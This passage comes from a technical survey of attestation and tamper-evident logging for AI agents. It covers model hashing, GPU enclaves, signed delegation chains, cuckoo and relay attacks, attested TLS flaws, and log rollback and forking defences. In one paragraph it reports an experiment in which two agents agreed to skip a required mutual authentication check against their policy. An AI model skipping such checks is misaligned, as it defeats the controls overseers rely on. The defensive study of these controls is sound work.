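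If the model runs on host A, software can hash the weights before loading them and include the hash in a measurement. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second would take 140 seconds. Omega measures each model once and reuses the result.

Adapters need their own hashes because they can change the model's behaviour while leaving the main file untouched.

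Large models usually run on graphics processors, so the weights have to leave the memory that the main processor protects. Bodea and colleagues use Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor that can protect its own memory and sign a report establishing its identity, firmware version and ability to protect data. The main processor then sets up an encrypted channel to the H100 and sends the weights over it. The H100's report describes the device, while software on the main processor hashes the weights. These two pieces of evidence have to be securely linked, since an attacker might otherwise present a report from another machine's graphics processor.

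Forough and colleagues cite tests in which the protection reduced throughput by only 4–8%. They also describe an older system, Slalom, that sends large matrix multiplications to an unprotected graphics processor and has a TEE on the main processor check the results. This protects the calculation without any attestation from the graphics processor.

Even with a trustworthy hash, an auditor needs a link between the model and a particular output. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes one for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. A TEE signs a record that combines hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text given to the model, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the output. A rejected applicant could then have an independent auditor check that the agency used the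 declared model and rules, without the applicant seeing either.

The same kind of record would suit the document agent. For each step, it could contain the hash of the context, the measurement of the model and the model's response. Bicakci cautions that such a record doesn't make an evaluation fair or correct. In the dispute over tx-23, the record could show that the approved model asked to send the email, but not that the employee wanted it sent.

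### A model on another company's servers

When an agent sends its context to a model on another company's servers, the evidence from the agent's own machine covers only the program that made the call. It can show which program was running and, if that program logs accurately, what the program sent and received. The model name in the log comes from the provider, which could serve a different model under the same name.

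The provider could supply its own evidence. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. The document agent could check the service's attestation report before sending anything, then store the report with its log.

Storing the report is not enough to prove what the model answered. An ordinary encrypted connection convinces the two parties at the time, but both have the keys that protect the messages, so host A could invent a response afterwards. To convince an auditor, the provider's protected software would have to sign something like

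H(context) ‖ H(response) ‖ model measurement ‖ nonce

with a key from its attestation report. The auditor could then check the model's part in the event separately from host A's.

Otsuka and colleagues mention another approach, SVIP, which derives an identity signal from a model's internal calculations. The signal is meant to show that a particular model produced a particular output. SVIP would not identify the agent, because thousands of agents at different companies may call the same model.

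If the provider offers none of this, the auditor can still attribute the email to the calling program on host A, which received the response and carried out the action. That may be enough to resolve the dispute, unless the vendor argues that the provider changed the model without notice.

### What could the agent do?

The tools available to an agent can also be evidence. If copy 17 had no tool for sending email, something else probably sent the message. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) uses the term *capability attestation* for evidence of what an agent may do, including its tools, the data it can reach and the limits on its behaviour.

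One method is to sign a list of permissions and attach it to the agent's identity. The list shows what somebody authorised, but the agent may have abilities that aren't on it. The paper also suggests measuring the tools themselves. If an agent's set of tools is fixed at the start of the session, its initial measurement can cover all of them. The attestation report would then show which agent was running and which tools it had.

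The authors call this idea speculative, and it doesn't suit an agent that installs tools or writes scripts as it works. Tools that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each pass review, but together they let an agent send out confidential documents.

### When one agent asks another

Suppose the document agent asks a separate mail agent to send tx-23. The gateway's record then points to the mail agent. To find out who made the request, the auditor needs evidence that connects the two agents.

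Current standards can handle one step of delegation. In the OpenID Foundation's "on behalf of" scheme, an agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that names the user and the agent separately. The new token identifies the document agent as acting for the employee. But Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that extends this to a chain of agents and lets every service trace the authority back to a person.

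A chain of signed grants could work roughly as follows. Let *G*₁ be the employee's grant to the document agent, with the permissions *S*₁. The document agent, whose key is sk₁₇, then gives the mail agent the grant

*G*₂ = Sign_sk₁₇(pk_mail ‖ H(task) ‖ *S*₂ ‖ H(*G*₁)),

where *S*₂ must not contain any permission that is missing from *S*₁. The mail agent signs *G*₂ to accept it and attaches both grants to its own log entry. The document agent can't easily deny making the request, and the mail agent can't invent one. If each key also appears in an attestation report, the auditor can trace the email from the gateway to the mail agent, then to copy 17, and finally to the employee's grant.

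The rule that permissions may only shrink is hard to enforce because services describe permissions differently. A program may not be able to tell whether "send messages" is broader than "reply to customers". Companies also keep their logs in different formats, and no standard ensures that they can be matched. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see which of their agents were communicating with each other.

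Hardware evidence doesn't remove these difficulties. Forough and colleagues list attestation across chains of agents as an open problem. They conclude that Omega does not fully solve how to trace results through long chains or how to show that every part of the evidence is recent. Another design, AttestMCP, adds attestation to the protocol that many agents use to connect to tools. It can help show that a tool server is genuine when the connection begins, but not that the content the server sends is true.

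Ordinary software outside the language models should verify the keys, reports and grants, and refuse the request if any are missing. The agents should not decide for themselves whether to carry out these checks. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, against their stated policy. The language models had apparently treated the rule as negotiable.

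## Can a second machine answer in place of the first?

Every quote from host A passes through host A's own software before it reaches the auditor. An attacker who controls that software can forward the auditor's challenge to host B and return host B's answer as host A's. The attacker can also do the work on host B and use host A's TPM to sign for it. An auditor who knows host A's key can detect an answer from host B's chip, but the second attack is much harder to detect.

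### The cuckoo attack

In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno named the first of these the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In Parno's example, Alice wants to check her PC for malware before she types a password. She trusts a small device, such as a USB fob, that can challenge the PC's TPM. She is sure that nobody has physically tampered with the PC, but she doesn't know the TPM's public key.

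Malware on the PC sends the fob's messages to a machine the attacker owns. That machine has loaded approved software, and its TPM has a genuine certificate from its manufacturer, so the fob receives a valid quote and reports that the PC is clean.

In the dispute over email tx-23, host A could be running the altered document agent while host B runs an approved copy. The auditor sends host A a nonce, and malware on host A forwards it to host B with the log head. Host B's TPM signs both in a quote. If the auditor attributes the quote to host A, they will wrongly conclude that host A had loaded the approved agent.

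Parno's attacker possesses host B and can break into its TPM, because TPMs are designed to resist only software attacks. The attacker can then read any secret that Alice encrypts to that TPM. The attacker doesn't need to break into the TPM to mislead an auditor. Host B's TPM can work perfectly and sign only true statements about host B, as long as the auditor thinks they are about host A.

### The faulty axiom

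Parno modelled the problem in predicate logic. In slightly simplified notation, On(*t*, *c*) means that TPM *t* is in computer *c*, and Claims(*c*, *t*) means that computer *c* reports that it contains *t*. The model has six axioms:

1. If a trusted person vouches for a computer's physical security, the computer is physically secure.
2. A TPM in a physically insecure computer is untrustworthy.
3. A TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy.
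4. A computer with a trustworthy TPM is trustworthy, because the TPM can report on its software.
5. A computer with an untrustworthy TPM is untrustworthy.
6. Claims(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*).

Suppose a trusted person vouches for host A, the attacker possesses host B with its TPM T_B, and malware makes host A report that it contains T_B. By axiom 6, On(T_B, A). The other axioms then lead to opposite conclusions:

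On(T_B, A) and A is secure → T_B is trustworthy → A is trustworthy

On(T_B, B) and B is insecure → T_B is untrustworthy → A is untrustworthy

Parno puts the blame on axiom 6, which accepts a computer's own report about which TPM it contains. Deleting the axiom would leave no way to establish that any TPM is in any computer, so it needs a replacement. One option is a hardwired connection to the TPM. Another relies on a person:

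TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ PersonClaims(*p*, *t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*)

The inventory entry that links host A to its endorsement key is a claim of this kind. If the operator under suspicion wrote the entry, the auditor can't assume TrustedPerson(*p*), and the conclusion no longer follows.

Removing the malware would also resolve the contradiction, but this solution is circular because the auditor wanted the TPM's evidence in order to find malware.

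### Nonces, cables and stopwatches

A nonce doesn't prevent a cuckoo attack. Host B receives it moments after host A does, so host B's quote is just as fresh.

Disconnecting host A from the network seems more promising, though it makes the attack harder rather than impossible. Without a connection, host A would ordinarily have to stay silent or let its own TPM answer. But Parno points out that it can be hard to tell whether an infected laptop's wireless connection is really off. More fundamentally, an attacker with physical possession of host B may be able to break into its TPM chip, extract the private key, and store it on host A with the TPM's certificate and a list of approved register values. The malware could then imitate host B's TPM with no connection at all. A remote auditor can't use this defense, because the auditor's challenge arrives over the same network.

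A *distance-bounding protocol* uses the speed of light to limit how far away the responder can be. If an answer arrives after time *t*, and the responder needs time *p* to compute it, the distance is at most

*d* = *c*(*t* − *p*)/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. The verifier has to know *p* very precisely. An error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimetres, and an error of one millisecond changes it by 150 kilometres.

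In 2008, a TPM took at least half a second to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth almost four times. Signing times varied considerably between brands and between signatures on the same chip. The hardware TPM that Rezabek and colleagues tested in 2025 was no faster. Some other roots of trust are quicker, but *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) concludes that their signing times still vary too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. Ordinary devices also lack the precise clocks and radios that these protocols need.

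Even a perfect measurement would give the distance to a device without identifying it. If host B is in the same rack as host A, knowing that the responder is within two metres doesn't show which host answered.

### Finding the chip inside a particular machine

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define the underlying task as *root of trust identification*. A verifier picks a physical device, receives a public key, and has to decide whether the root of trust inside that device issued the key. A secure protocol should almost always accept the right key and almost never accept any other.

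In their motivating example, the host of a confidential meeting wants proof that the guests' phones kept their microphones off. Each phone has a TEE that protects a log of microphone use. A dishonest guest records the meeting on their own phone, then submits a genuine log with a valid attestation from an accomplice's phone, whose microphone was off.

Connecting a cable to the guest's phone stops a nearby phone from answering directly, but malware on the guest's phone can still forward the messages. Even if the root of trust answers only challenges that arrive by cable, the attacker can connect a device to the accomplice's phone by cable and repeat the challenge there. In general, if one machine can deliver a challenge, another machine with the same kind of interface can repeat it.

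The paper's solution is to have the user put a finger on the verifier's fingerprint reader and then on the phone's. The verifier uses the fingerprint to hide a random challenge, which only a device that has read the same finger can recover. On many phones, the reader connects directly to the TEE, so malware can't forward the reading. The protocol doesn't require identifying the user. It would fail if the attacker already had a copy of the fingerprint, and it assumes that nobody has altered the hardware.

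Few servers have fingerprint readers, so Parno's options are closer to what a data centre could use. Parno considers a special port wired directly to the TPM the safest, but thinks manufacturers are unlikely to add one. An ordinary USB port isn't secure enough, because software on the machine controls the route from the port to the TPM. Of the options that seem practical, Parno prefers printing a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case. Someone could replace the label, so the owner would have to guard it until enrolment.

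The owner has to identify a TPM chip only once, because its endorsement key is permanent. Some TEEs protect privacy by using short-lived keys that show only that the device belongs to a group. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues note that the verifier has to identify such a device again in every session.

### One machine or any machine in the fleet?

The main defence against the cuckoo attack is to compare the key that signed the quote with the one enrolled for host A. Host B's TPM can't sign with host A's attestation key (AK), so its quote fails this check.

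The verifier has to know the right identifier beforehand, because agreement on an identifier isn't enough by itself. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) places the cuckoo attack in a wider family of attacks in which two honest parties end up connected to the wrong partner. The paper shows that including both devices' identifiers in the exchange doesn't prevent this when users don't know which identifier belongs to the device in front of them.

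Many verifiers deliberately accept any genuine processor with the right measurements instead of checking for one particular machine. For example, a cloud service may run the same software on thousands of servers and send each request to whichever one is free. Its clients use this policy, which makes host A and host B interchangeable.

It also means that the whole system is only as safe as its weakest machine. If each of *n* machines has an independent chance *p* of being under an attacker's control, the chance that the attacker has at least one acceptable machine is

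1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 10,000 machines independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63%. A verifier that accepts any of these machines faces that risk, compared with 0.01% if it accepts only host A.

Firms have good reasons to accept any machine in a fleet, since machines fail and agents move between them. They can still record which machine produced each piece of evidence. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists identifiers unique to each processor that a verifier can obtain for Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, and uses them to let an owner certify its machines. A firm could admit any approved machine and save its identifier with the log, so that an auditor could later tell one machine's records from another's. A certificate showing only that a machine belongs to the firm would not let the auditor do this.

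### When host B borrows host A's TPM

Checking for host A's key doesn't help if the signature comes from host A. Suppose an intruder has a small program on host A that can use the TPM. The altered document agent runs on host B, writes a false record about email tx-23 and sends the record's hash to the program. The program requests a quote from host A's TPM with that hash and the current nonce.

The quote now has the right AK, a fresh nonce and host A's real register values, and it matches the inventory. The auditor's only mistake is to assume that the software on host A produced the record. The attacker needs only continued access to host A's TPM, which a dishonest operator already has, and doesn't have to break any hardware or copy a key.

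Fink, Sherman and colleagues, in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), studied a version of this attack on public kiosks, such as cash machines and voting terminals. The attacker removes the real kiosk, puts an impostor in its place, and connects the two. The user's smart card holds the real kiosk's public AK and challenges the impostor, which relays the real kiosk's correct answers.

The paper's defence is to time the answers. The card requests a series of quotes, measures the total time from the TPM's own clock readings at the start and end, and compares it with times recorded earlier in a safe setting. With an ordinary Dell desktop and its TPM, 200 exchanges took about 149 seconds, and by the paper's calculation an extra delay of 0.82 milliseconds would be noticeable. To stay below that limit while transferring 1.5 megabytes, an attacker would need a link of 14.8 gigabits per second, which the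 paper argues would require a visible cable.

This result looks fragile. The experiment timed the TPM and the smart card separately, without testing the whole path. The calculation also used only the largest cluster of measurements. In the full data, the TPM's times jumped by 4 milliseconds and the smart card's by 0.6 seconds, for reasons unrelated to any attack, and the paper says false alarms are likely. If the verifier tolerated a jump of 0.6 seconds over 200 exchanges, each exchange could take 3 milliseconds longer, enough time for light to travel 450 kilometres and back. A fast cable to another machine also wouldn't look suspicious in a data centre.

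Controlling access to the TPM seems more useful. The measures that keep an unauthorised local script away from the TPM also stop a remote borrower, though an administrator can get around most of them.

A confidential VM is harder to borrow unless it contains only a logger, in which case host B can send the logger false events.

### Attested TLS

Many systems check attestation evidence while opening a network connection. For example, the auditor's collector could do this when it connects to host A to receive log entries as the agent writes them. The collector must verify that the other end of the connection is inside the machine that the evidence describes.

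Most secure internet connections use TLS. During the opening *handshake*, the client picks a random secret *x* and sends the key share *gˣ*, and the server picks its own secret *y* and sends *gʸ*. Both can compute the shared secret *gˣʸ*, but an eavesdropper can't. The server signs the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the shared secret and the handshake messages.

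*Attested TLS* adds attestation evidence. The server's TEE produces a report whose data field contains something from the connection, such as a hash of the server's public key. Designs differ in when they create and send the evidence:

- **Before the handshake.** Intel's RA-TLS puts the evidence in the server's certificate. Sardar (2025) notes that such evidence isn't fresh for each session.
- **During the handshake.** The client sends a nonce, and the server returns a new report in the same exchange. This saves time.
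- **After the handshake.** The two sides first set up an encrypted connection and then exchange evidence tied to it. This takes at least one more exchange of messages.

### Diversion and relay attacks

In a *diversion attack*, the client reaches a genuine TEE on the wrong machine. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) that RA-TLS and a proposed successor send evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. The client therefore learns what software the server runs but not which server it is. An attacker who can redirect network traffic can send the client to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. The collector might then store host B's entries under host A's name. The attacker can use a single compromised TEE of the accepted kind, anywhere in the world, against every such connection.

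In a *relay attack*, the client connects to the attacker, who presents evidence from a genuine machine and can read and change everything the client sends. If the connection carries log entries, the attacker can also add false entries that the collector will attribute to the attested agent.

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) uses AI agents as its motivating case. If the evidence contains only the client's nonce, an attacker just needs a genuine agent that will answer that nonce. If the evidence also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key.

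Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing, used the stronger version. Its server put the following value in the report:

SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on AMD and Intel hardware. An attacker who extracts the server's temporary private key can impersonate the service and receive data meant for it. When the entry appeared in March 2026, the vulnerability had no patch or complete workaround.

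*TLS and TEEs*, by the platform's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, explains the weakness. The evidence shows that a genuine TEE created the public key, but not that the TEE took part in the key exchange that protects this connection. If the private key leaks, the attestation adds no protection.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet state the missing property formally. Suppose a client accepts evidence *e* in a session with the secret *k*, and the server produced *e* in a session with the secret *k′*. A properly bound protocol guarantees

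ClientAccepts(*e*, *k*) ∧ ServerProduces(*e*, *k′*) → *k* = *k′*.

The guarantee has three levels, depending on which secret *k* stands for. At the lowest level, *k* is the shared secret *gˣʸ*; at the middle level, it is the key that protects the client's last handshake message; and at the top level, it is the key that protects the client's data. Each level implies the ones below it.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that all seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake were insecure. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. They doubt that attestation during the handshake can reach the top level.

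Several projects have responded. According to the same draft, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable code on 22 July 2026. The next day, the people behind a proposed internet standard withdrew it. The company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. The draft describes Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service as still vulnerable. The draft is a working document by some of the people who found the flaw, but its underlying analysis passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 conference.

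### How likely is a key leak?

The main disagreement is over how realistic it is to assume that the private key leaks. The vulnerability entry mentions physical access and side channels. Sakurai argues that a leak would require a physical attack, but excludes bugs in the protected program and unknown flaws in the TEE. Miladinovic and colleagues say their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, but they don't want to depend on that alone.

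Sardar and colleagues consider other ways someone could obtain a key. A bug in the program could reveal it, or somebody could supply it from outside at start-up and keep a copy. The key could also be predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, and a valid attestation report doesn't show how the software generated its key.

The wider view seems right for AI agents, because an attacker may be able to trick an agent into revealing a key held in its own VM, without any physical attack.

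The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity. The draft argues that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing because several hardware attacks have lower scores. This is weak evidence, since two of the best-known physical attacks on the list, including TEE.fail, have no score. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing products, makes a fairer distinction in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. It accepts the findings but points out that the flaw breaks one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation in general.

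### Binding the evidence to the session

One fix keeps attestation inside the handshake but changes the server's signature to tie the evidence to the handshake so far. Miladinovic and colleagues plan to adopt this fix and expect it to reach the middle level of binding.

In 2024, Sardar favoured attestation during the handshake because it avoided extra delay. Sardar and colleagues now recommend attestation after the handshake, when both sides have the final keys. They also argue that many users need this later exchange anyway, to repeat attestation during a long connection. The client must withhold sensitive data until the evidence arrives. The Internet Engineering Task Force has set up a working group on attested TLS, which Sardar (2026) describes as the organisation's first with formal analysis in its charter.

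A design from September 2026, TLSLatch, adds attestation to existing services without changing their TLS software. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, tie the evidence to the server's key share for the current connection:

*b* = H(server role ‖ group ‖ *gʸ*),

where "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the key exchange. It works as follows:

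1. A small program in the confidential VM watches the server's connections and records each key share that the server sends.
2. It requests a report containing *b*, but only for a key share that belongs to an active connection on that machine.
3. A program on the client's side lets the handshake begin but holds back the client's later messages.
4. The client computes *b* from the key share it received and compares it with the report. If they match and the report is acceptable, the messages go out. Otherwise, the program drops them.

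An attacker who has stolen the service's certificate key could start a new connection with its own key share, but would have no report for that share. Passing on the genuine key share doesn't help either, because the attacker doesn't know *y* and so can't decrypt the data.

Sardar and colleagues argue that evidence must cover a shared secret to prevent relays, but TLSLatch's evidence covers only a public value. Its security proof instead assumes that the watching program endorses only key shares that the protected server generated and uses itself. If malware could make the program endorse a key share from outside the server, the relay attack would work.

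The proof doesn't cover resumed connections or data sent before the handshake finishes. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any machine the client accepts and hasn't copied *y*. TLSLatch can therefore show that the connection ends in an approved machine, but the collector still has to check whether that machine is host A.

In tests on a server with a Hygon processor, small requests took 57–66% less time than with an existing gateway that puts one encrypted connection inside another. A faster batch mode confirms many connections afterwards. That would be too late to protect a secret, but it might suit a log collector, which can mark entries as unconfirmed until the evidence arrives.

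### The program on the other side of the TEE

A secure connection to host A's TEE doesn't show which program gave the TEE its data. This matters especially for Intel SGX, which protects one part of a program, called an *enclave*. An ordinary application outside it calls the enclave's functions and supplies the inputs. If a malicious application calls a genuine enclave, the enclave's attestation is still valid.

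*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends RA-TLS to cover the calling application as well. A background program, the Attester Daemon, measures the application's code when the system is installed and again when the application calls the enclave. The daemon then obtains a TPM quote, and the connection's certificate contains evidence about both the application and the enclave.

The design treats evidence relayed from another machine as a specific threat. The daemon has an enclave of its own, which derives a key from a secret in the processor and the identity of whoever signed the enclave's code. In simplified form,

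K = KDF(processor secret, signer's identity),

where KDF is a function for deriving keys. The application's enclave derives the same K only if it has the same signer and runs on the same processor. It uses K to check that the daemon's evidence answers its own request. If malware on host A brought in evidence from host B's daemon, the check would fail, because host B's processor would give a different key.

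PRA-TLS also makes it harder for host B to borrow host A's TPM. SELinux, a Linux security feature, allows only the daemon to use the TPM's attestation functions. IMA measures the SELinux policy at start-up, so a verifier can detect a changed policy.

The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, another program for analysing protocols, and built a prototype. The protection of the daemon and the restriction on the TPM depend on the Linux kernel, which the researchers assume nobody can modify after start-up. They exclude attacks that exploit flaws in the kernel or the daemon. The design also relies on IMA, and Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which Ruffin and colleagues found five vulnerabilities that could let attackers evade IMA-based checks in Keylime.

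If the kernel is sound, PRA-TLS could show that the approved agent on host A called the enclave that signed a log record. An intruder with an ordinary account on host A would then struggle to submit records from host B. An operator who could take over the running kernel could still submit them by passing host B's requests to the enclave as if they came from the approved agent.

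## Can old or copied records pass as new ones?

A log can mislead an auditor even if host A signed every entry in it. The operator might present an old quote, leave out the newest entries, restore the machine to an earlier state, or run two copies of it. The signatures are valid in all four cases because they were made with the right key.

| Act | What the operator does | Does a nonce stop it? |
|---|---|---|
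| Replay | Presents an old quote as a current one | Yes |
| Truncation | Removes the newest entries from the log | Only if trusted hardware stores the latest log head |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier copy of the machine and continues from there | No, if the keys and counters go back too |
| Forking | Copies the machine and runs both copies | No, if the copy includes the keys and counters |

A nonce stops replay, as it did in Sokolov's experiment.

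Truncation is harder to stop. Suppose host A's log has 400 entries and the operator deletes the last ten. The remaining 390 still match the head *h*₃₉₀, which the logger signed when entry 390 was the latest. If the auditor asks for a fresh signature, the logging software can sign *h*₃₉₀ again with the auditor's nonce, so a new signature doesn't show that the log is complete.

In a rollback, the operator restores a backup made after entry 350, and the machine writes a new entry 351. The agent's memory, the software keys and any counters kept in files return to their earlier values, so nothing on the disk shows that the original entries 351 to 400 existed. The restored machine can still answer fresh nonces. Firms also restore backups for innocent reasons, such as a failed disk.

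An auditor who saved an earlier head can detect truncation and rollback up to that point. If the auditor has *h*₄₀₀ and the log now ends at entry 390, or has a different head at entry 400, somebody has changed the log. Entries written since the auditor last saved a head don't have this protection.

### One log becomes two

Suppose the document agent runs in a virtual machine, and the operator copies the machine after entry 100. Both copies have the same signing key and the same head *h*₁₀₀. Each then writes its own entry 101 about email tx-23. In the first copy, *e*₁₀₁ records that the employee confirmed the email. In the second, *e*′₁₀₁ records that the agent sent it without asking. The new heads are

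*h*₁₀₁ = H(*h*₁₀₀ ‖ *e*₁₀₁)

*h*′₁₀₁ = H(*h*₁₀₀ ‖ *e*′₁₀₁).

The firm shows the first log to the employee's auditor and the second to the vendor's auditor, so it can blame the employee in one dispute and the vendor in the other. Each auditor checks the chain, the signature and a fresh nonce, and every check passes.

Neither auditor alone can detect the fork. The employee's auditor receives exactly what it would receive if the second copy didn't exist, so any rule that accepts an honest log must also accept this one. Zhao's proof about omitted actions works the same way.

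The auditors can detect the fork by comparing heads. Two different heads for position 101, both signed with the same key, prove that the key signed two histories, though not which one is true. Every later head depends on entry 101, so the two logs' heads can't match again without a hash collision. To hide the fork, the operator therefore has to permanently prevent the auditors from comparing heads.

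Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, call this behaviour *equivocation*, which means telling different stories to different parties. In their example, a storage server receives a request from one client and hides it from another. Each client then builds on a different history, and neither can find out unless they compare their histories.

### What a TPM's counters can show

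Restoring a disk doesn't change some of the numbers a physical TPM keeps, such as the reset count, which goes up at every full restart. Suppose the logger writes this count at the start of each session, and the log so far contains sessions 7, 8 and 9. If the operator restores a backup from session 8 and restarts the machine, the next session will be number 10. The log will then jump from 8 to 10, which suggests that a session is missing but doesn't prove it, because a crash before the logger started in session 9 would leave the same gap. The reset count also won't reveal deleted entries at the end of the log if the operator removes them without restarting the machine.

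A *non-volatile monotonic counter* is more precise. It can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. The logger can raise it by one for each entry and ask the TPM to sign the counter's value together with the new log head. If the operator rolls the log back from entry 400 to entry 350, the counter stays at 400, so the TPM can no longer sign a head for position 351. An auditor who sends a nonce gets a signed value of 400 and can see that fifty entries are missing.

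A counter used this way can still give two different records the same value, because raising it and signing its value are separate commands. While the counter is at 101, a program can ask the TPM to sign *h*₁₀₁ and then *h*′₁₀₁, both with the value 101. The operator can't invent a second history after the counter has moved on, but can prepare both versions while it is still at 101.

Extending a register with every log head closes this gap until the next restart, which clears the register. Both heads would end up in the same register, so neither log alone would match its value.

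### Putting the log in trusted hardware

*Attested Append-Only Memory*, or A2M, puts the log itself inside a small trusted component. The machine can add an entry but has no command to replace one. If *x*ᵢ is the value in position *i*, the component computes

*d*ᵢ = H(*i* ‖ *x*ᵢ ‖ *d*ᵢ₋₁),

so the latest value covers the whole history. A verifier can make two kinds of request, each with a nonce. A *lookup* returns a signed statement of what is in a given position, and an *end* request returns the last entry and its position. If the operator has cut off the end of the log, the answer to an *end* request won't match the shortened version.

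In the fork example, both copies of the virtual machine would have to use the same A2M component. The first to add an entry would get position 101, and the second would get 102. A lookup of position 101 would give both auditors the same answer.

The component has limited storage, so it also has a command to forget old entries. It then returns "forgotten" for those positions and "unassigned" for positions that have not been filled yet. This distinction would be useful for agents' logs, which firms won't keep forever. In their draft format for agent conversation records, Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months. An auditor who asks for an older entry could learn that it once existed and that the firm deleted it.

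One component can hold several logs, so an operator could show a different one to each auditor. Chun and colleagues therefore make the component's key and the log's identifier part of the machine's identity, and verifiers have to know both in advance. For host A, this means adding the log's identifier to the inventory.

A2M was designed for groups of servers that keep copies of the same data. Without trusted parts, such a group can give correct results and keep running only if fewer than a third of its servers are faulty. A2M raises that limit to just under half by preventing equivocation. A software version of A2M slowed a file server by about 4% in one test, but that doesn't show how fast a chip would be.

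### A counter that signs

Two years later, Levin, Douceur and colleagues, in *TrInc*, showed that the trusted component doesn't need to store the log. Their device, which they call a trinket, contains little more than a counter and a key. To sign an entry, the machine sends the entry's hash and the counter's new value. The trinket signs

(trinket's identity, counter's identity, old value, new value, hash)

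and then sets the counter to the new value. Because the trinket moves the counter and signs in a single operation, there is no moment at which it can sign two entries for one position.

If the first copy of the virtual machine submits *e*₁₀₁, it gets a statement that the counter moved from 100 to 101. If the second copy then submits *e*′₁₀₁ for position 101, the trinket signs a statement that the counter moved from 101 to 101. Trinkets issue such statements so that a verifier can learn the current value by sending a nonce. A careful verifier accepts an entry only if the new value is higher than the old one, so *e*′₁₀₁ fails. The verifier also has to check that each entry starts where the previous one ended, because a trinket allows jumps. A move from 101 to 105 may mean the logger skipped some numbers, but it can't hide an entry, since the trinket will never sign anything else for positions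 102 to 105.

An operator might also try to delete the counter and create another with the same identity. The trinket prevents this by giving each new counter a number from a second counter that nobody can reset. It also stores its most recent statements, so a power cut doesn't leave a gap that looks like a hidden entry.

Levin and colleagues argue that nothing much smaller would work. If a device has to sign *n* entries but has fewer than log₂ *n* bits of memory, it has fewer than *n* possible states, so it must sign two of the entries from the same state. When it signs the second, it has no trace of having signed the first, and an operator can exploit this to get conflicting statements. A million entries need about 20 bits, which is hardly more than a counter.

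Levin and colleagues tested TrInc and A2M on a smartcard. Adding an entry took 188 milliseconds with TrInc and 552 with A2M. Retrieving one took 0.01 milliseconds with TrInc, which keeps entries in ordinary memory, and 304 with A2M. The cards date from 2009, and their slow speed was a real obstacle at the time. Levin and colleagues attribute it to manufacturers designing trusted hardware for a few operations at start-up, not for constant use. Signing one Merkle root per batch would reduce the number of these slow operations, as it does with quotes.

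TrInc gives no evidence about the software on the machine, so that evidence has to come from a quote. A trinket can be a USB device, and it signs any hash it receives, whether from host A or host B. An operator with two trinkets could also show a different one to each auditor. The inventory therefore needs to list which counter on which trinket belongs to the document agent's log.

### When someone copies the counter

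All of these guarantees assume that only one copy of the counter exists. A virtual TPM's counter is part of its saved state, so copying a virtual machine together with its virtual TPM also copies the counter and the signing key. If the counter is at 100 before copying, both copies can raise it to 101 and sign different entries, even though each virtual TPM is working correctly. The same can happen with a virtual machine that contains a software version of A2M or TrInc.

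Chun and colleagues considered five places to put A2M: an outside service, an isolated program, a separate virtual machine (their example is a virtual TPM), the hypervisor and dedicated hardware. All five could protect the log from an attacker who has taken over only the application, but only the outside service and the dedicated hardware work against a dishonest operator.

A confidential VM can stop the host from reading the virtual TPM's memory, but a counter must be saved to a file to survive a restart. Encrypting that file stops the operator from editing it, but the operator can still replace it with an older encrypted copy.

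The counter can be kept in a physical chip or an outside service, which the virtual TPM must check before signing. Alternatively, each agent instance can store nothing and create a new log key when it starts, as in the scheme for telling fifty copies apart. A restored machine then appears as a new instance, unless the operator copied it while it was running.

### Erasing old keys

The laptop log by Sinha and colleagues replaced its secret key after every entry, so that malware arriving later could not forge the earlier ones. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, had described this approach in 1998. Their logger shares a first key A₀ with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *e*ᵢ it computes

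Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Zᵢ = HMAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ),

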